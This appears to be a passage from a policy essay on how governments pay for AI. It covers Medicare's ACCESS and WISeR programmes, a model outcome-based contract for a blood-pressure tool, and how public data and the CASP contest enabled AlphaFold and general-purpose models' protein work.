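Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began ACCESS in July 2026, which pays organisations to manage chronic conditions using technology that may include AI. For a patient with diabetes or heart disease, the fee is up to $420 in the first year. Medicare pays 80% of it and holds back half of its share until the results are known, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* (2026). An organisation gets the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their targets, such as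 lower blood pressure. It gets less if its patients go to other Medicare providers too often for the same kind of care.

This is a big improvement on paying for installation, but the payment doesn't depend on how many patients would have met the targets without the programme. People often enrol when a reading is unusually high, and the next one tends to be lower even without treatment. Suppose an organisation is paid $420 for each of 1,000 patients, or $420,000 in total, and half of them meet their targets. If 20% would have met them without the programme, each extra success costs $1,400. If 45% would have, each extra success costs $8,400, though the total payment is the same.

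The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, plans to raise the share of patients who must have successful outcomes each year and to publish results adjusted for how ill the patients were (CMS). The first full results will not be available for some time, because organisations have up to 425 days after a patient joins to report them. Medicare is expanding the programme before then, and the additions include lung disease, substance use and giving up smoking (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

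WISeR gives AI companies very different incentives. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed advance approval for certain procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste. Private companies review the requests, often with AI, and earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. Lars Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a clinician must review every refusal and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But within three months of the launch, officials had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of refusals.

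WISeR has reduced the number of targeted procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. The study found that in the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six states relative to the rest of the country, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20%. The number of procedures that didn't need approval barely changed. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger.

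Fewer procedures are a good result if patients didn't need them, and most of these have little proven benefit. But we can't tell from the study which patients went without something that would have helped. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. Officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors quoted in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous". In July the Senate voted along party lines to keep it, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

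Hospitals receive no separate payment for most medical AI. Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that they have therefore favoured AI for administrative tasks, where the savings are more reliable. If Medicare pays a fixed fee that assumes an hour of a doctor's time and AI cuts that to half an hour, the hospital keeps the difference. Makers of medical devices want Medicare to pay separately for approved AI services. That would help useful tools that don't save hospitals money, but it would also reward use alone, as HITECH did. In a November 2026 roadmap, the government instead favours paying for better health and lower costs.

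Public buyers of AI for schools are at an earlier stage. In April 2026, the UK government invited companies to develop AI tutors for pupils aged about 13 to 15, with school tests planned for 2026 and wider use from 2027 (Education Business, *Edtech companies invited to develop AI tutoring tools*, 2026).

### A contract for one AI tool

Suppose a state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, wants an AI tool that helps nurses treat high blood pressure. The tool reads the measurements patients take at home and suggests changes in medication, which a nurse practitioner approves or rejects. The state recruits 40 clinics with 500 eligible patients each. It gives the tool to 20 clinics chosen at random, and the other 20 get it a year later.

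The outcome is the share of patients whose blood pressure is below an agreed level after 12 months. The company receives $30 per patient for its running costs, or $300,000 for the 10,000 patients in the first 20 clinics. It also earns $1,000 for each additional patient whose blood pressure is under control, compared with the clinics still waiting for the tool. If 58% of patients reach the agreed level with the tool and 50% without it, the company earns a bonus of $800,000 for the 800 additional patients. If there's no difference, it gets only the $300,000.

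Clinics vary, so some of the gap will be due to chance. If control rates typically differ by about 8 points between clinics, chance alone will often produce a gap of two or three points between two groups of 20. The state could pay the bonus only for gaps of at least 5 points. This would sometimes deny a useful tool the bonus, so a state that can recruit more clinics should set a lower threshold.

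The company would have several ways to cheat, or at least to earn money without making anyone healthier:

- It could enrol only the easiest patients. The state should count everyone who was eligible at the start, including people who never used the tool.
- It could encourage nurses to repeat a measurement until the number looks good. Independent staff should measure a random sample of patients in all 40 clinics, in the same way and with the same effort to reach people.
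- The tool could recommend too much medication. The state should also track fainting, falls and hospital admissions, and withhold the bonus if they rise.
- The company could switch to a cheaper, less accurate model after the trial. The state should repeat a smaller trial each year and make part of the later payments depend on it.

A government with few AI experts could manage such a contract, because it doesn't have to judge how the tool works. It does need people who can run a trial and spot cheating, and MSF's complaint about the vaccine scheme suggests it also needs someone who understands the seller's costs. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a central AI team to advise government agencies. Without one, officials would have to rely on the companies for advice, which would make lobbying easier. Companies would no doubt press the state to pay for something easy to deliver, such as the number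 of patients enrolled, so the state should choose the outcome it will pay for and publish it before inviting bids.

The state could become locked in to one supplier once nurses depend on the tool and it holds years of readings. Before paying the first bonus, the state could require the company to move a sample of records into a competitor's system and show that nurses can use them there. It could also reserve some clinics for a second supplier. The vaccine scheme similarly reserved money for later entrants, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute. Kremer and colleagues warn that reserving money this way weakens the incentive to be first when a product needs a lot of research, but a blood-pressure tool needs much less research than a new vaccine.

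The contract doesn't specify how many nurses a clinic employs, so a clinic could use the time it saves to treat more patients or to cut staff. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI, which would give clinics a reason to keep these nurses and expand what they do. But a fee for each visit would also encourage clinics to schedule visits that the tool had made unnecessary.

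## Research funding: protein structure prediction

A state can write a contract for lower blood pressure because it knows what it wants and can measure it. In basic research it's harder to know in advance what to order, so governments mostly rely on push funding, such as research grants. Push funding helped produce the tomato harvester and paid for much of the groundwork for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold earned two of its creators half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry but brought Google little direct revenue, so sales alone can't explain why the company built it.

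### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and most drugs work by binding to a protein. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). The folding problem is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

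Researchers can't predict a protein's shape by checking every possible one. By one estimate from 1969, a small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10^47 shapes, more than even the protein itself could pass through in the lifetime of the universe. Researchers made more progress by comparing related proteins from many species. *Starting at Go*, a review of these methods, explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. Pairs that change together are therefore probably close to each other, which rules out most shapes.

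### Public data and a blind test

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that other people had worked out in laboratories. Since the 1970s, biologists have deposited about 130,000 unique structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free online archive. It grew out of a collection at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, according to the think tank IFP. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure before they could publish a paper about it. Producing these structures again would cost about $13 billion, at $100,000 each. Governments paid for a large part of the original work.

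AlphaFold also needed the amino-acid sequences of related proteins, which genome sequencing had made plentiful. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) credits both the archive and the growth of sequencing with much of the earlier progress in the field.

The test was a contest called CASP, which computational biologists started in 1994 and have held every two years since. For each round, the organisers collect the sequences of a new set of proteins whose shapes a laboratory has just solved, or is about to solve, but hasn't made public, so competitors can't look up the answers. Competitors typically get three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

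The main score runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the share of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% scores 77.5. CASP's assessors treat a prediction that scores 90 as roughly as accurate as a structure determined by experiment.

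The contest is cheap because laboratories determine the test proteins' structures anyway for their own research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it $638,990 in 2024, according to the grant record for the *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. At that rate, 26 years of CASP would have cost about $17 million, roughly a thousandth of the value of the archive.

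Up to 2016, the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

### What DeepMind added

The archive and the contest had been open to everyone for more than two decades before AlphaFold, but progress had been slow. Public money alone therefore wasn't enough to solve the problem, and it doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in 2020. Better machine learning explains more of the timing, and DeepMind had the computing power and a dedicated team to apply it.

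DeepMind also had an unusual motive. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, says the company chose a problem where it could tell "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded (Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). Moult is an outsider, but his account fits what happened. Google gained prestige, and the decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside the company. DeepMind may have hoped to profit later, since it launched a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, to build on the research.

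The developer's rule shows why free data and a good test matter to such a company. Suppose that success would be worth $400 million in prestige, recruitment and later products, that the chance of success is 20%, and that the work costs $100 million. The expected result is

20% × $400 million − $100 million = −$20 million

Now suppose a reliable test halfway through shows whether the method will work. The company can stop after spending $50 million if the answer is no, and the expected result becomes

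20% × ($400 million − $50 million) − $50 million = $20 million

If the company also had to pay for just 1% of the Protein Data Bank, which would add $130 million, the project would make a large loss even with the test. All these figures except the cost of the archive are invented. Real tests are less decisive, but DeepMind's score in 2018 showed that it was well ahead of its rivals and still far from 90.

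A shared test also lets every team see which methods work. University researchers, including Debora Marks's group at Harvard, developed methods that AlphaFold built on, and groups outside DeepMind have since reproduced and extended much of it. At the 2026 contest in Rome, a joint team from Nankai University and China's national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, Xinhua reported. Universities would probably have solved the problem eventually without DeepMind, though it's easier to improve on a method once someone has shown that it works. I'd guess that public money made AlphaFold possible and that DeepMind brought the solution forward by some years.

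A company attracted to a field by a test may leave after passing it. DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, although the database remains available. Moult found this unsurprising but said that "a whole string" of related problems remains unsolved, including how proteins switch between shapes.

### Effects on research and drugs

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. Until then, only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, and many entries covered a fragment of the protein (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). A year later the free database of predictions held more than 200 million structures.

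AlphaFold hasn't replaced the people who work out structures in laboratories. Hill and Stein found that biologists deposited new experimental structures at almost the same rate after its release, up to early 2024. Most of the later deposits used data collected after July 2021, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Many used a prediction as the starting point for interpreting their x-ray data. By the end of the period, more than half of the x-ray studies that reported a starting model for a protein with no close known relative were using AlphaFold.

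There are good reasons to keep doing experiments. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while biologists often want to know its shape when a drug or another protein is attached. In one comparison, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Hill and Stein also suggest that experts may keep doing experiments because they prefer the work they trained for.

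The effect on other biology was larger. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which the prediction added little, with proteins that had none. After AlphaFold, the number of papers on the second group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the first, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Papers on the second group also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which suggests AlphaFold caused the change. But the comparison is relative, so some of the increase may come from researchers moving away from well-known proteins rather than from additional research.

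Google DeepMind (2025) makes a stronger claim, citing an Innovation Growth Lab analysis which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. Productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold 2 sooner, which would explain how its users could submit so many more structures while the total barely changed. DeepMind supported the analysis, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods.

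The evidence on drugs is less encouraging. Hill and Stein found no increase up to 2024 in the number of published experiments testing whether potential drugs bind to proteins with newly predicted structures, an early step in drug discovery. However, the margin of error is wide, and companies keep much of this work secret. The Innovation Growth Lab found only moderate and mixed effects on patents and clinical research.

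One likely reason is that drug companies can't learn from a structure alone whether a protein matters in a disease. Biologists have to establish that with expensive experiments on cells and animals, and they had barely studied many of these proteins before their structures were predicted. Papers linking these proteins to disease have increased since then, so more drug research may follow. So far, though, automating the expensive work of determining structures has mostly increased demand for these experiments.

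### Tasks without data or a test

Protein folding had two features that many valuable tasks lack. Researchers had already collected many correct answers, and anyone could score a new answer objectively. A claim that a protein causes a disease is harder to score, because the experiments take years and can give conflicting results. *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, an article in The Scientist, mentions newer prizes for simulated cells, longevity and Alzheimer's disease. A longevity prize would be hard to judge, because it takes decades to find out whether people live longer.

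Household chores could be a better candidate. Open X-Embodiment already provides shared data, and a public laboratory could add a blind test. Robots would wash and fold unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar flat, and judges would record the damage, the time taken and the minutes of human help, including help from remote operators. Each result would cost more than in CASP, because someone has to provide the flats and watch the robots, but it would give buyers and developers better evidence than a company's own video.

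A bad test could direct effort towards the wrong goal, as the payments for electronic health records did. CASP is less prone to this because its score measures almost exactly what biologists wanted, and each round uses new proteins, which makes it hard to train for the answers.

### The Genesis Mission

The main US effort to build such resources is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Department of Energy is building a shared platform that gives researchers data, computing and AI tools. The table lists some of the larger items, as reported by GovCon Wire and IFP.

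| Agency | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $380 million | 20 automated laboratories, with the Astera Institute |
| National Science Foundation | Up to $100 million | Datasets ready for AI |
| National Science Foundation | Over $80 million | Data infrastructure |
| Department of Energy | $320 million | Shared platform |
| Department of Energy | $294 million | Research teams working on set challenges |
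| Department of War | Over $200 million in 2026, over $1.3 billion in 2027 | Includes a biosecurity project |

Not all of this money is new. IFP reports that most of the Department of Energy's share came from its regular budget, and computing specialist Glenn Lockwood argues that the department has relabelled earlier funding. Congresswoman Deborah Ross pointed out at a hearing that the administration had also proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and terminated billions of dollars in grants (AIP). If the cuts fall on laboratories that would have produced the next archive, the programme could weaken the kind of research that made AlphaFold possible.

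The programme is also stronger on data than on tests. The July announcement lists 18 challenges, from childhood cancer to the electricity grid, and none has a numerical target. IFP wants the Department of Energy to choose fewer challenges and define measurable outcomes. The department has already defined such outcomes for nuclear energy, where it aims to halve reactor deployment times and cut operating costs by more than 50%. Tests would take up little of the budget, since $5 billion would cover CASP's 2024 grant almost 8,000 times.

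The government can't realistically outspend the AI companies. IFP estimates that industry recently invested over $100 billion in new data centres, at least 20 times the July commitments, which also cover several years and many things besides computing. IFP therefore suggests that the government concentrate on what companies are unlikely to provide, such as basic science and data from its particle accelerators and other large instruments. The AlphaFold case supports this, since DeepMind had plenty of computing power but would have been unlikely to pay for fifty years of laboratory work.

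### What it costs to redirect scientists

Governments can also offer grants for research on a chosen topic, but it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH set money aside for specific subjects. He measured how similar each subject was to a scientist's earlier publications, then compared the effect of similarity with the effect of more money.

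The NIH would have to offer a scientist about four times as much expected funding to persuade them to move one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier draft of the paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Such a move is small. In an example from the paper's online appendix, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys goes on to work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of one against dengue. Scientists' equipment, knowledge and interests are all specialised, and laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 an item.

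If it costs $1 million to redirect one scientist for a year, the $100 million for AI-ready datasets would redirect only about 100. But Myers also found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His estimates are for established researchers, and students who haven't yet specialised may be cheaper to attract.

Shared data can change what scientists study without a funder paying each of them to switch. CASP and the Protein Data Bank let AI researchers work on biology without running a laboratory. AlphaFold's database then made neglected proteins easier to study, and biologists shifted towards them using their existing grants.

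### Could general-purpose models do it anyway?

If general-purpose AI models can soon solve scientific problems that nobody prepared for them, governments may not need to build special datasets and tests. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to predict protein structures from the 2024 CASP contest without using specialised neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 on average, close to the first AlphaFold's score in 2018, though on different proteins.

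However, Fable 5.2 had access to databases of known sequences and structures, and without them its score fell to 24.1. Even with the databases, the agents got less than half of AlphaFold 3's score on proteins for which they could find no similar structure. Some of their ability also comes from biological data in their training. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that the latest Claude models could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins, but not after he shuffled the sequences.

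Protein design is a similar case. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets. Horsman notes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) that Claude did this by running specialised models that protein designers already use. Laboratory tests then showed which designs worked.

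General-purpose models are improving quickly and may make it unnecessary to build a separate AI system for each scientific problem. That would weaken the case for public spending on new models. It would weaken the case for spending on data and tests less, because general-purpose models still draw on public databases, and Zheng and colleagues needed CASP's proteins to find out how good the models were.
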